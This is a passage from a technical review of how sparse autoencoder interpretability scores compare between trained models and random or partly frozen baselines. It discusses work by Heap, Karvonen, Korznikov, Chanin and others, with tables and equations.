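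The published latents mostly support this reply, and they suggest that the problem goes further. The label "polite expressions of gratitude" scored 0.95, although it has nothing to do with the letters "cou". In the step-0 model, a latent that fires on "Sant", as in "Santorini", has a label describing past tense verbs, which scored 0.92. In the trained model, a latent that fires on "Kre" has a label about words beginning with "Re", which scored 0.96. Perhaps the scorer can tell real marks from false ones without much help from the label, for instance because a marked fragment of a word looks unusual. Scoring each latent with another latent's label would show how much of the 0.95 depends on the label.

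In the trained model, by contrast, the labels often miss a clear pattern. All five examples for one latent in layer 28 mention Procter & Gamble, but Llama described the latent as fragments of words, and the label scored 0.71. Part of the trained model's lower average therefore reflects the difficulty of writing the labels. A better explainer might raise the trained model's score but leave the random models' scores about the same, because their latents are already easy to label.

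Labels that get the context wrong can still score well on fuzzing, but switching to detection does not fully fix the problem. Heap and colleagues also ran detection, and the curves for the trained and random transformers were again similar.

### SAEBench's comparison on Pythia-1B

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with a wider set of measures. They trained SAEs with about 16,000 latents each on layer 10 of Pythia-1B, one set on the trained model and another on its step-0 version.

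| Measure | What it tests | Which model's SAEs did better |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Whether one or a few latents identify a known category, such as a profession or a language | Trained, clearly |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether deleting a few latents stops a classifier from using an irrelevant cue, such as gender | Trained, clearly |
| KL divergence score | Whether the model's predictions survive when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations | Trained, clearly |
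| Auto-interpretability, by detection | Whether labels predict where latents fire | Trained, slightly |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether deleting the latents for one category leaves other categories alone | Random |

The auto-interpretability result largely agrees with Heap and colleagues. The narrow gap may partly reflect the test's design. The scorer judged 14 passages per latent, ten of them drawn at random. Since a typical latent is inactive on nearly all random text, a scorer that always answered "no" would get about 71% right, which leaves little room for good labels to score higher.

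The other results are harder to read, because Karvonen and colleagues designed these measures to compare SAEs on the same model. The KL score, for example, is

$$\frac{D_{\text{zero}} - D_{\text{SAE}}}{D_{\text{zero}}},$$

where $D_{\text{zero}}$ is the change in the model's predictions when zeros replace the activations and $D_{\text{SAE}}$ is the change when the SAE's reconstruction does. The step-0 model predicts essentially at random with or without its activations, so there is hardly anything for a good SAE to preserve. SCR and TPP measure changes in the accuracy of probes, and the probes for the random model start from a much lower level. Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, advises against using either measure for SAEs at all.

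The trained and random models also have different baselines in sparse probing. Without an SAE, a probe on the full residual stream was 94% accurate for the trained model and 84% for the random one. The 84% is not very surprising, because the probe receives an average over all the tokens in a passage, and a list of the words is often enough to recognise French or a product review about toys. Hewitt and Liang's untrained encoder did well on parts of speech for much the same reason.

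Comparing SAEs with raw residual stream values within each model avoids the problem of unequal starting points. On the random model, the SAEs did about as well as probes on the raw values, or worse, so their latents had isolated nothing useful. On Gemma-2-2B, a trained model, every SAE that Karvonen and colleagues tested did significantly better than the same number of raw values. This is decent evidence that SAEs gain something from a trained network that they can't get from a random one. However, the evidence covers only categories with labelled data, which correspond to a small fraction of the latents.

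### One-layer models and board games

*Towards Monosemanticity*, the 2023 paper that reported the Arabic-script latent, also included a random-weight control. The researchers shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer model, which keeps the distribution of the weights exactly the same, and trained an SAE on the result. Many of the latents fired on single tokens, such as "span", "file" and "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers couldn't describe them sensibly. They concluded that training had created a richer structure than the text alone would produce.

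The 2023 and 2025 teams saw much the same latents, but their results seem opposed because they evaluated those latents differently. In 2023 the researchers set the single-token latents aside and judged the rest by eye. The automated score used in 2025 averages over all the latents, and the single-token ones keep that average high.

"Towards Monosemanticity" (2023) also argues that, because an SAE's training ignores the rest of the network, the input text can't explain why a latent's effect on the output makes sense. In the paper's test, a language model was given a latent's label, written from its activations, and asked which of a set of tokens the latent makes more likely. The model was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. In a network with random weights, a latent's effect on the output should have no relation to its label, so accuracy should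 be about 50%. This test would be a useful addition to the Pythia comparison, where the usual scores are based only on where a latent fires.

The clearest advantage of trained networks over random ones appears in board games. Before SAEBench, Karvonen and other researchers trained SAEs on language models that play chess and Othello. The true state of the board is always known, so they could check latents against it without asking a language model for labels. SAEs on the trained models did far better than SAEs on random ones. Heap and colleagues accept this result and suggest that language is different because words are sparse and already correspond to concepts that people recognise.

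Comparing a trained network with a random one is informative only if the property being tested has to be computed from several parts of the input. A chess model, for example, receives a list of moves, and no single move shows where all the pieces are. The model has to compute the position from the whole game, which a random network can't do. The concept "vegetables" doesn't meet this condition, because a single token is enough to identify it.

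### What the tie says about the score

Heap and colleagues titled the January 2025 version of their paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They changed the title for ICLR to state that automated interpretability metrics do not distinguish trained and random transformers, which is the claim the evidence supports. If an untrained model scores 0.88, a score of 0.79 or even 0.90 for a trained model is not evidence that its latents match anything it learned.

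Subtracting the baseline from the trained model's score doesn't measure what training contributed, because the two scores describe different kinds of latents. For Pythia-6.9B the difference is −0.09, but training made the model harder to explain only in the sense that the trained model's latents respond to things like postal addresses, which are harder to put into words than the token "old".

The tie also doesn't show that SAEs find nothing in trained models. The latents that combine several tokens under one description are absent from the random versions, and the board-game results would be hard to explain if SAEs recovered only the structure of the input. The average score doesn't reflect this difference between trained and random versions, and reporting the entropy next to it would help. The control is also practical to run, since the experiments took about an hour per version for Pythia-160M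 and about 70 hours for Pythia-6.9B on a single GPU.

Experiments on untrained transformers leave open whether training the SAE itself matters when the network is trained. For trained networks, Korznikov and colleagues report a similarly close result, with interpretability scores of 0.87 for partly random SAEs and 0.90 for ordinary ones.

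## Sparse autoencoders with parts frozen at random values

Heap and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs on a randomised network. Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the trained network, fixed part of the SAE at random values, and trained the rest. The first version of their paper, from February 2026, reported that these partly random SAEs match ordinary ones on three standard scores. A revision in November added significance tests and narrowed the conclusion. The paper also tests SAEs on artificial data, where the correct directions are known.

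### 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions

The artificial activation vectors have 100 dimensions. Each is a sum of a few features from a fixed list of 3,200,

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\,c_i\,\mathbf{f}_i,$$

where $\mathbf{f}_i$ is a random direction, $b_i$ is 1 when the feature is active and 0 otherwise, and $c_i$ is a random positive size, typically near 1. About 20 features are active at a time. In one version of the data all features are equally common. In the other, which imitates real language models more closely, the commonest are active on one input in 16 and the rarest on about one in 316,000. Earlier tests of this kind mostly used about twice as many features as dimensions, which makes the problem much easier than 32 times as many.

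Korznikov and colleagues gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, matching the data exactly. They counted a feature as recovered if any decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it. The best of 3,200 random directions would reach only about 0.35, so a recovery cannot be due to chance.

| SAE type | How it chooses active latents | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, unequal frequencies |
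|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | The largest activations across a batch of inputs | 0.1% | 9% |
| JumpReLU | Activations above a learned threshold | 0.1% | 7% |
| Matryoshka | As BatchTopK, but the first part of the dictionary must also work alone | 0.03% | 7–9% |
| TopK | The largest activations on each input | 99.9% | 43% |

BatchTopK and JumpReLU reached an explained variance of 0.67 on the first kind of data and 0.71 on the second. An SAE can therefore explain two thirds of the variance in its input while finding only three of the 3,200 directions that produced it. This is direct evidence against the premise that sparse reconstruction leads to the true directions.

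The 7% to 9% of features that are recovered account for a disproportionate share of feature activity, because almost all of them are among the most common. Under the paper's distribution of frequencies, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all activity. The rarest half account for less than 1%, so an SAE loses very little by ignoring them. If the 43% that TopK recovers are also the most common, they account for nearly all the activity. This doesn't help someone looking for a rare feature, such as one for a dangerous behaviour. Frequency also doesn't explain the failure on the first dataset, where every feature is equally common.

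TopK found nearly all the directions, so the data contained enough information to recover them, but the other three types failed to extract it. The task is hard because features interfere with one another. Two random directions in 100 dimensions have a typical cosine of 0.1, so 20 active features add interference of about $0.1\sqrt{20} \approx 0.45$ to a reading along any other direction. An active feature reads about 1, but so do roughly 40 of the 3,180 inactive ones by chance. Even an encoder that knew all the true directions would therefore often pick the wrong latents.

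Korznikov and colleagues call TopK's success surprising and suggest that its simpler selection rule may be more stable on this data. TopK also has an advantage elsewhere. On SynthSAEBench, an artificial dataset whose features are correlated and arranged in hierarchies, the average cosine between a true feature and its nearest latent was 0.64 for TopK with 20 active latents and 0.83 with 100. The other types scored between 0.31 and 0.50, with explained variance of at least 0.77. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) used SAE decoders as starting points for a slower, classical method of finding the directions in artificial data. The method scored 0.87 out of 1 for recovery on unfamiliar inputs when it started from a TopK decoder, and it reached 0.94 within five rounds. It scored 0.30 when it started from a random dictionary and needed about 50 rounds to catch up. Starting from ReLU and JumpReLU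 decoders helped less, but consistently.

On a real language model, a trained TopK SAE does about as well as TopK SAEs with frozen parts. The February paper takes this to mean that TopK's success on artificial data does not carry over to real activations. It could equally mean that TopK also succeeds on real activations but the scores used there cannot detect it, which is closer to the November version's conclusion.

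### Three ways to freeze an SAE

The true features of real activations are unknown, so the second half of the paper relies on null controls. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on two open language models, using layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. The dictionaries had 73,728 latents for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama. Every SAE was trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order. Each took about 12 hours on one GPU, so most research groups can afford to run the controls.

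| Control | What stays random | What training can change |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen decoder | The direction that each latent adds | When each latent fires |
| Frozen encoder | The direction along which each latent reads the activations | The threshold for firing, and the direction that each latent adds |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Most of each decoder direction, which must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start | When each latent fires, and the rest of the direction |

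The team drew the random directions in two ways. "Uniform" directions are equally likely to point anywhere. "Matched" directions have the same covariance as the real activations, so they point more often where the activations vary most. A matched dictionary is not purely random, because its covariance comes from the trained network and reflects the overall shape of the activations, though not any particular feature.

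These results are for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma, with an average of 160 latents active. SAEBench's sparse probing test measures whether a few latents, here one or five, identify a known category. Guessing scores 0.5 on this test.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder, uniform | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
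| Frozen decoder, uniform | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.768 | 0.562 |
| Frozen decoder, matched | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder, uniform | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |
| Frozen encoder, matched | 0.112 | 0.609 | 0.682 | 0.400 |

Causal editing tests whether SAE latents can be used to change one attribute of an entity without changing its others. For example, to move Paris from France to Japan in the model's output, the researcher encodes the activations for "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE, trains a mask that selects which latents to copy from Tokyo to Paris, and decodes the result back into the model. After a clean edit, the model places Paris in Japan but still completes "People in Paris speak" with "French". The score averages how well the edit changes the chosen attribute and how well it preserves the others.

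An edit that does nothing fails the first part and passes the second, so it scores about 0.5 rather than zero. A JumpReLU control on Llama in the paper confirms this. It collapsed in training, with an explained variance of 0.000 and a probing accuracy of 0.500, but still scored 0.485 on causal editing.

### Which control ties on which score

The abstract reports that random SAEs score about as well as trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The random scores come from more than one SAE, which is easy to miss in the abstract. In the table, the frozen decoder with matched directions scores 0.69 on probing but only 0.55 on causal editing, while the soft-frozen decoder scores 0.73 on causal editing but only 0.66 on probing. The body of the paper gives the soft-frozen decoder a mean interpretability score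 of 0.88. The tables also compare the trained SAE with whichever of the five controls did best on each score, which favours the controls a little.

None of the controls reconstructs as well as the trained SAE. The matched frozen decoder leaves 43% of the variance unexplained, compared with 15% for the trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues point out that the soft-frozen decoder reconstructs as well as a fully trained ReLU SAE, but ReLU is an older design that reconstructs less well than BatchTopK.

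The gaps on the other model and layer are similar for reconstruction but not for the rest. For BatchTopK:

| Model and layer | SAE | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 19 | Fully trained | 0.887 | 0.806 | 0.512 |
| | Soft-frozen decoder | 0.812 | 0.758 | 0.509 |
| | Frozen decoder, matched | 0.555 | 0.730 | 0.493 |
| | Frozen encoder, uniform | 0.562 | 0.722 | 0.492 |
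| Llama, layer 16 | Fully trained | 0.805 | 0.766 | 0.533 |
| | Soft-frozen decoder | 0.699 | 0.752 | 0.519 |
| | Frozen decoder, matched | 0.426 | 0.689 | 0.491 |
| | Frozen encoder, uniform | 0.424 | 0.713 | 0.492 |

The causal editing scores are close together here because none of the SAEs can do the edits. Even the trained ones score barely above doing nothing. Layer 12 of Gemma is the only proper test of causal editing, and there all eight fully frozen SAEs (four for each of two SAE types) score 0.08 to 0.32 lower than the trained ones.

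The November revision marks which differences are statistically significant. Each score has 30 comparisons, covering five controls, two SAE types and three layers. The trained SAE does significantly better than the control in all 30 on explained variance, in 21 on probing with one latent, and in 20 on causal editing. On causal editing, the soft-frozen decoder is not significantly worse than the trained SAE in any of its six comparisons, while the fully frozen controls are significantly worse in 20 of 24. The four exceptions are all JumpReLU SAEs on layer 19, where the trained SAE scored too low for a control to do significantly worse.

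Some of the remaining ties are noisy. On Llama, the uniform frozen decoder scores 0.709 on probing against 0.766 for the trained BatchTopK SAE. The difference isn't significant, but it is too large to treat the scores as equal. So the claim that random SAEs match trained ones holds up only for the soft-frozen decoder, and mainly on interpretability and causal editing.

### Random directions with a trained encoder

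Interpretability and sparse probing scores depend only on the latents' activations, which the encoder alone determines. Chanin calls sparse probing an encoder-only metric for this reason. In the frozen-decoder control, the encoder still trains freely, so its latents can learn to fire on French text or product complaints even though the directions they add to the reconstruction are random.

The close result on probing therefore shows that a latent can be a good detector without a learned decoder direction. This is a useful warning for anyone who steers with a good detector's decoder direction, but it isn't evidence that the SAE learned nothing. Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, go further and call an SAE with a frozen decoder uninterpretable because it has not learned a dictionary. That is fair for its decoder directions but not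 for when its latents fire, which is what a label describes. They also mention an older sparse coding result that random dictionaries perform well when only the encoder is trained.

For labels, the frozen encoder is the more relevant control, because it randomises when each latent fires. Label scores fall under this control. Korznikov and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label 200 latents per SAE and scored each label by detection on 100 passages, half of which activated the latent. The trained BatchTopK SAE had a mean score of 0.90. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7.

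With 160 of 73,728 latents active on each token, a latent fires on about one token in 460. A frozen-encoder latent is therefore a random direction in the trained network's activation space with a very high threshold. For the 30% of these latents, a language model can still say something useful about the tokens that pass the threshold. Szegedy and colleagues saw the same with random directions and pictures of digits. A single label that scores 0.75 is thus weak evidence that its latent is special, although an average of 0.90 over 200 latents is well above what random encoders achieve.

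The paper also shows example latents from the controls, with labels about future deadlines, measurements, and kindness. These examples are striking, but the researchers chose them from the highest-scoring latents, and most come from the soft-frozen decoder, whose encoder could still learn such concepts.

### How much a soft-frozen decoder can learn

The soft-frozen decoder carries most of the paper's case, so it matters how random it is. Korznikov and colleagues argue that it cannot represent real features except by luck. A decoder direction that must keep a cosine of 0.8 with its random start can move only within a cap around that start. The chance that a given feature lies in any of the $m$ caps is at most

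$$m\,e^{-n\tau^2/2},$$

where $\tau$ is the required cosine and $n$ is the number of dimensions. With $m = 73{,}728$, $n = 2{,}304$ and $\tau = 0.8$, this is about $5 \times 10^{-316}$. They conclude that the control's good scores must come from efficient combinations of nearly fixed random directions.

The bound is correct, but it concerns an exact match. The paper does not calculate how far a direction can move towards a feature without reaching it. Write the decoder direction as

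$$\mathbf{d} = \tau\,\mathbf{r} + \sqrt{1-\tau^2}\;\mathbf{u},$$

where $\mathbf{r}$ is the random start and $\mathbf{u}$ is a direction at right angles to it, which training can choose. All three vectors have length 1. If $\tau = 0.8$, the learned part has length $\sqrt{1-0.64} = 0.6$. When $\mathbf{u}$ points as nearly as possible at a feature, the cosine between $\mathbf{d}$ and the feature is about 0.6. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions have a typical cosine of $1/\sqrt{2304} \approx 0.02$, so the latent can be about 29 times better aligned with the feature than chance would make it.

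A cosine of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of 37 degrees and a cosine of 0.6 to 53 degrees, which add up to 90. A latent that starts within 90 degrees of a feature can therefore move 37 degrees toward it and reach a cosine of at least 0.6. Half of all latents start that close, although the chance of an exact match is practically zero.

A stricter threshold reduces the room for learning only slowly:

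| Required cosine with the start | Largest angle moved | Length of the learned part | Compared with a typical random cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 37° | 0.60 | 29 times |
| 0.95 | 18° | 0.31 | 15 times |
| 0.99 | 8° | 0.14 | 7 times |
| 0.9998 | 1° | 0.02 | About equal |

In high dimensions, even a latent whose decoder vector has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with a random vector can be 15 times better aligned with a feature than chance.

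The results suggest that the SAE uses this limited freedom to move its decoder directions. The uniform frozen and soft-frozen decoders start from the same kind of random directions and differ only in whether those directions can move. On layer 12, allowing limited movement raises explained variance from 0.430 to 0.785, and removing the limit raises it to 0.852. Limited movement therefore provides 84% of the gain from training the decoder. Across both SAE types and all three layers, the figure is between 80% and 84%. On causal editing at layer 12, limited movement provides the whole gain, from 0.56 to 0.73. Korznikov and colleagues describe the adjustments as vanishingly small, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers.

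But better reconstruction doesn't prove that the decoder moved towards real features. Matched directions contain no particular feature, yet they raise the frozen decoder's explained variance from 0.430 to 0.570, about a third of the total gain. Some of the soft-frozen decoder's movement may be similarly generic. One could test this by extracting $\mathbf{u}$ for each latent and comparing it with the directions in a fully trained SAE, or with the $\mathbf{u}$ vectors from a second soft-frozen SAE with a different random start. If they agree far more than chance, the control has learned something about the network; if they don't, the paper's original reading is much better supported.

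Korznikov and colleagues chose the value 0.8 based on ordinary training runs. After 5% of the training steps, a JumpReLU SAE already had an explained variance of 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end of training, and most of its decoder directions had barely moved. After 10%, explained variance was 0.82, and the cosines between the decoder directions and their starting directions clustered near 0.8. They call this lazy training, by analogy with networks that reduce their loss through small changes to random weights.

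Their observation covers only the first tenth of training. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu followed SAEs for much longer and measured whether two runs with different random starts learn the same directions. In a small transformer trained on a modular arithmetic task, reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, when agreement between runs was no better than between random dictionaries. Agreement then rose for more than 1,000 epochs, to an average cosine of 0.73, or 2.4 times the random level. On one layer of Pythia-410M, it eventually reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the random level. So reconstruction does improve first with nearly random directions, consistent with the lazy-training account, but with longer training SAEs can learn something that doesn't depend on their random start.

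In the November revision, which adds an ablation of the 0.8 threshold, Korznikov and colleagues are more cautious about the mechanism. They hypothesize that the encoder mainly selects from a random dictionary rich enough to express almost anything, but they "do not claim a confirmed mechanism".

### Features spread over several latents

Another objection is that SAEs may learn features collectively, so that a concept such as "French text" might correspond to a handful of latents, none of which matches it alone. Most of the paper's tests would miss this. The artificial-data test checks only the nearest latent, the interpretability score labels one latent at a time, and the main probing score uses one latent. The revised paper discusses this possibility in an appendix.

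When the probing classifier can use five latents instead of one, the gap between the trained SAE and the best control widens in five of the six settings. For BatchTopK on layer 12 it grows from 0.03 to 0.05, and for JumpReLU on the same layer from 0.002 to 0.05. Korznikov and colleagues accept that learned latents seem better at combining complementary information. The five-latent gaps are also easier to trust, since Chanin found the five-latent score less noisy.

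However, this objection needs a limit, or it could be used to excuse any result. Even a random dictionary can build any feature out of enough latents if it has far more directions than dimensions. The trained SAE therefore shows learning only if it builds features with fewer latents or more accurately than a frozen one. The five-latent scores are modest evidence that it does.

Even if the objection is right, it is a better defense of the SAE than of its labels, because each label describes only one latent. If "French text" is spread over five latents, the label on any one of them is at best a partial description, and someone who monitors or deletes that latent will miss the other four.

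### The same control on images and satellite data

Korznikov and colleagues compared latents by eye on CLIP, using existing SAEs for layers 3, 5, 7 and 9 of its image network and SAEs of the same design with random, untrained encoder and decoder weights. They do not report how many latents in each group look coherent, so the comparison illustrates the problem but does not measure it.

A numerical comparison on CLIP differed from the language-model results. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) scored latents against known concepts in labelled photographs of birds and everyday scenes. Its matching scores dropped sharply when an untrained SAE or random activations replaced the trained SAEs, and TAPAScore, another of its measures, fell nearly to zero. This doesn't contradict the language-model results, because an entirely untrained SAE is easier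 to outperform than one with a trained encoder. But it shows that a score can distinguish a trained SAE from a random one when someone has specified the concepts in advance.

Benson and colleagues used the frozen-decoder control on networks that turn satellite data into a vector for every 10-metre square of land. Their SAEs had 1,024 latents, with an average of 16 active per square. They compared trained and frozen decoders on three criteria using AlphaEarth, a set of such vectors from Google.

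| Measure | Trained | Frozen decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Variance left unexplained | 2.7% | 22% |
| Latents that match at most one of 20 concept groups, such as water or cropland | 88% | 89% |
| Typical distance over which a latent's activation changes | 20–33 km | 23 km |

The trained SAEs are clearly better at reconstruction but tie on the two measures of what the latents are like. Benson and colleagues attribute the tie to sparsity. A latent counts as matching a concept group if its AUROC is at least 0.65, and a latent that is usually zero can reach that only by being active on at least 30% of the group's squares. The average latent is active on 1.6% of all squares, so most latents match no group (80% of them in the trained SAE), and a latent that matches no group counts as specific. Any sufficiently sparse code will therefore do well on this measure, whatever its directions.

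Sparsity produced nearly all of the SAE's improvement over the original dimensions of the AlphaEarth vectors, which match a median of 12 of the 20 groups. A comparison with those dimensions alone would have made the SAE look very successful. On a second set of satellite vectors, the frozen decoder left 47% of the variance unexplained, compared with 8.4% for trained SAEs, so the advantage of trained SAEs in reconstruction is not limited to AlphaEarth.

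Benson and colleagues also tried using the SAE to warn when a model that predicts tree height is working on unfamiliar land. Measuring distance in the SAE's code gave better warnings than measuring it in the original vectors. An untrained random sparse code gave the same improvement on AlphaEarth and about a third of it on the other dataset. A sparse code can therefore help for some purposes without revealing anything about the network.

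### From a verdict on SAEs to a verdict on their scores

In the paper's February abstract, Korznikov and colleagues concluded that SAEs "in their current state do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". In a summary posted online, they put it more bluntly, calling SAEs "barely better than random baselines". In the abstract of the version for ICML, a machine learning conference, they report the same three ties but conclude that current metrics are insufficient to certify that SAEs have learned meaningful features. They also changed the sentence about artificial data, from SAEs in general recovering 9% of true features to three of four types recovering 7% to 9%. In the full text of the revision, they call the work a critique of evaluation and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

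The revision changes the claim as well as softening the tone. The February conclusion depended on the assumption that ties meant trained SAEs had learned no more than random ones, but the scores might have missed what the trained SAEs learned. Trained SAEs clearly won on reconstruction, and on causal editing at layer 12 against the fully frozen controls, which is evidence that the assumption does not hold in general.

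The broader reading still appears in later work. In a short review of related work, Chanin summarises the paper as finding that random-feature baselines match trained SAEs on all three scores, and does not distinguish between the controls. Benson and colleagues cite only the narrower finding that frozen decoders nearly match trained ones on interpretability metrics, and recommend reporting such scores next to those of a frozen-decoder baseline.

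The revision ends by recommending that anyone who proposes a new kind of SAE train all three controls on the same data and settings and evaluate them on the scores they plan to cite. It also recommends repeating this with several random seeds if possible, and reading the gap on each score separately instead of declaring one overall pass or failure. For the paper's own SAEs, this procedure supports the claims that training the decoder improves reconstruction and that training the encoder makes latents easier to label. It does not support treating a latent's decoder direction as a feature of the network just because the latent's label scored 0.90.

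## Whether SAE benchmark scores can detect a random dictionary

When a partly random SAE scores as well as a trained one, either the SAE learned little from training or the score can't detect what it learned. Chanin, who co-authored SAEBench, investigated the second possibility in May 2026 by auditing six of the benchmark's scores.

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Sparse probing | How accurately a classifier can recognise a category, such as French text, from a few latents (five datasets) |
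| sae-probes | The same, with 113 datasets and a more careful way of fitting the classifier |
| Auto-interpretability | How well a language model can predict from a latent's label where the latent fires |
| RAVEL | How cleanly swapping latents changes one attribute of an entity and preserves the others (the causal editing test) |
| SCR | How far deleting the latents for an irrelevant cue, such as gender, repairs a classifier that relies on it |
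| TPP | How much more deleting the latents for one category harms that category's classifier than the classifiers for other categories |

SCR and TPP depend on how many latents the researcher deletes, so "TPP top-50" means TPP with 50 latents deleted.

### Five runs on the same SAE

Chanin took an SAE with about 65,000 latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models, and ran each test on it five times with different random seeds. The SAE stayed the same, so any spread in the results is noise in the scoring. If the standard deviation across runs is $s$, two SAEs that are each scored once must differ by at least

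$$t_{0.025,\,4}\,\sqrt{2}\,s \approx 3.93\,s$$

before the difference is significant at the 5% level. The $\sqrt{2}$ is there because both scores are noisy. The multiplier $t$ is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$.

| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest difference one run can resolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
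| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Auto-interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR top-10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| TPP top-500 | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| TPP top-50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

For TPP top-50, the threshold is almost as large as the score, so another SAE would have to score nearly double or close to zero to be distinguishable in a single run. The RAVEL score is less noisy than the two scores it averages, which measure successful changes and preserved attributes. Each has a standard deviation of nearly 0.02, but their errors mostly cancel in the average.

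### Scores that fall as the SAE trains

Training should improve an SAE, so a good score should rise as training proceeds. Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at 28 checkpoints. Scores for auto-interpretability, RAVEL and both kinds of probing improved throughout. TPP improved when the test deleted ten latents or fewer, but fell for all four SAEs when it deleted 50 or more. SCR also fell for all four with 50 or more deletions, and it fell for both BatchTopK SAEs with ten.

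Chanin infers from the decline that an untrained SAE would beat a trained one. This goes too far, because these trends leave out the first 100 million tokens. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced both scores and tested them by checking whether they improved during training. On average both did, and SCR reached 85% of its final value within 20 million tokens. The two results are compatible if the scores rise quickly at first and then slowly fall.

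The audit does not explain the fall. One possible cause is feature splitting, in which several narrow latents replace a broad one. A single latent for women might become separate latents for "she", "her" and first names, so deleting a fixed number of latents would remove less of the concept. Karvonen and colleagues proposed this to explain why SCR gets worse in most types of SAE as the dictionary grows. Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to keep some broad latents, generally improved with size. In the audit, their TPP top-100 scores also fell about half as fast as those of the BatchTopK SAEs.

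But splitting should hurt small deletions too, and TPP improved with training when few latents were deleted. Collateral damage probably explains some of the rest. The SCR score is

$$\frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{before}}},$$

where $A_{\text{before}}$ and $A_{\text{after}}$ are the biased classifier's accuracy before and after the deletions, and $A_{\text{clean}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained without the bias. If gender takes up 20 latents and the test deletes 500, the other 480 may include latents that the classifier needs to recognise professions. $A_{\text{after}}$ then falls, and it may fall further in a better SAE, where each latent carries more of its own concept. On a smaller Gemma Scope SAE, SCR rose to 0.41 with 50 deletions and dropped to 0.30 with 500, as this account would predict. For TPP, reporting the intended and the unintended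 damage separately would show which of the two changes during training.

### Scores compared with known features

A score can be stable and rise with training but still measure the wrong thing. Checking for this requires data whose true features are known. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built artificial activations from 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Two thirds of the features form trees, like "golden retriever" under "dog" under "animal". A feature in a tree can be active only if its parent is, and never together with a sibling. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents because a real language model probably has more features than any SAE has latents.

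The benchmark has two main measures of how well an SAE recovers the true features. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each decoder direction with a different true direction and averages the absolute cosines. F1 measures how accurately each latent fires when its matching feature is active. The best SAE reached an F1 of about 0.88, while probes trained on the correct answers averaged 0.97. SAEs therefore do worse than these probes even on data built so that every feature is a direction.

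Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data and built artificial versions of sparse probing, TPP and SCR. Auto-interpretability and RAVEL need real language, so this test can't cover them. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and MCC. A correlation of 1 means the score puts the SAEs in the correct order.

| Score | Few latents | More | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1, 4, 16 latents) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
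| TPP (10, 100, 500 deleted) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP on features too rare for the SAE to learn | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR (10, 100, 500 deleted) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

The rare features were a negative control. The SAEs should have no latents for them, so scores on these features shouldn't track SAE quality. But TPP tracked quality better on the rare features than on the features the SAEs could learn. SCR top-500 tends to rank the better SAEs last.

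Sparse probing does reasonably well, but its scores saturate. With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE identified single features with over 99% accuracy, even though their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

The audit also included a perfect oracle, an artificial SAE whose decoder is the first 4,096 true directions and whose encoder outputs the exact feature activations. Its MCC and F1 are both 1, but it ranked below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on SCR top-10.

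### Deliberately broken SAEs

Chanin broke a trained SAE in three ways. The first version has random weights. The second also has random weights, but its firing threshold is adjusted so that as many latents are active as in the original. The third keeps the trained encoder but shuffles the decoder, so each latent adds a direction that belongs to another latent. Shuffling doesn't change the set of directions, so even MCC can't detect it.

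The second and third versions were also rebuilt from a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 latents and run through all six tests, three times each. In these runs, both kinds of probing used five latents, and SCR and TPP deleted ten.

| Score | Intact | Shuffled decoder | Random weights, matched sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Auto-interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
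| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
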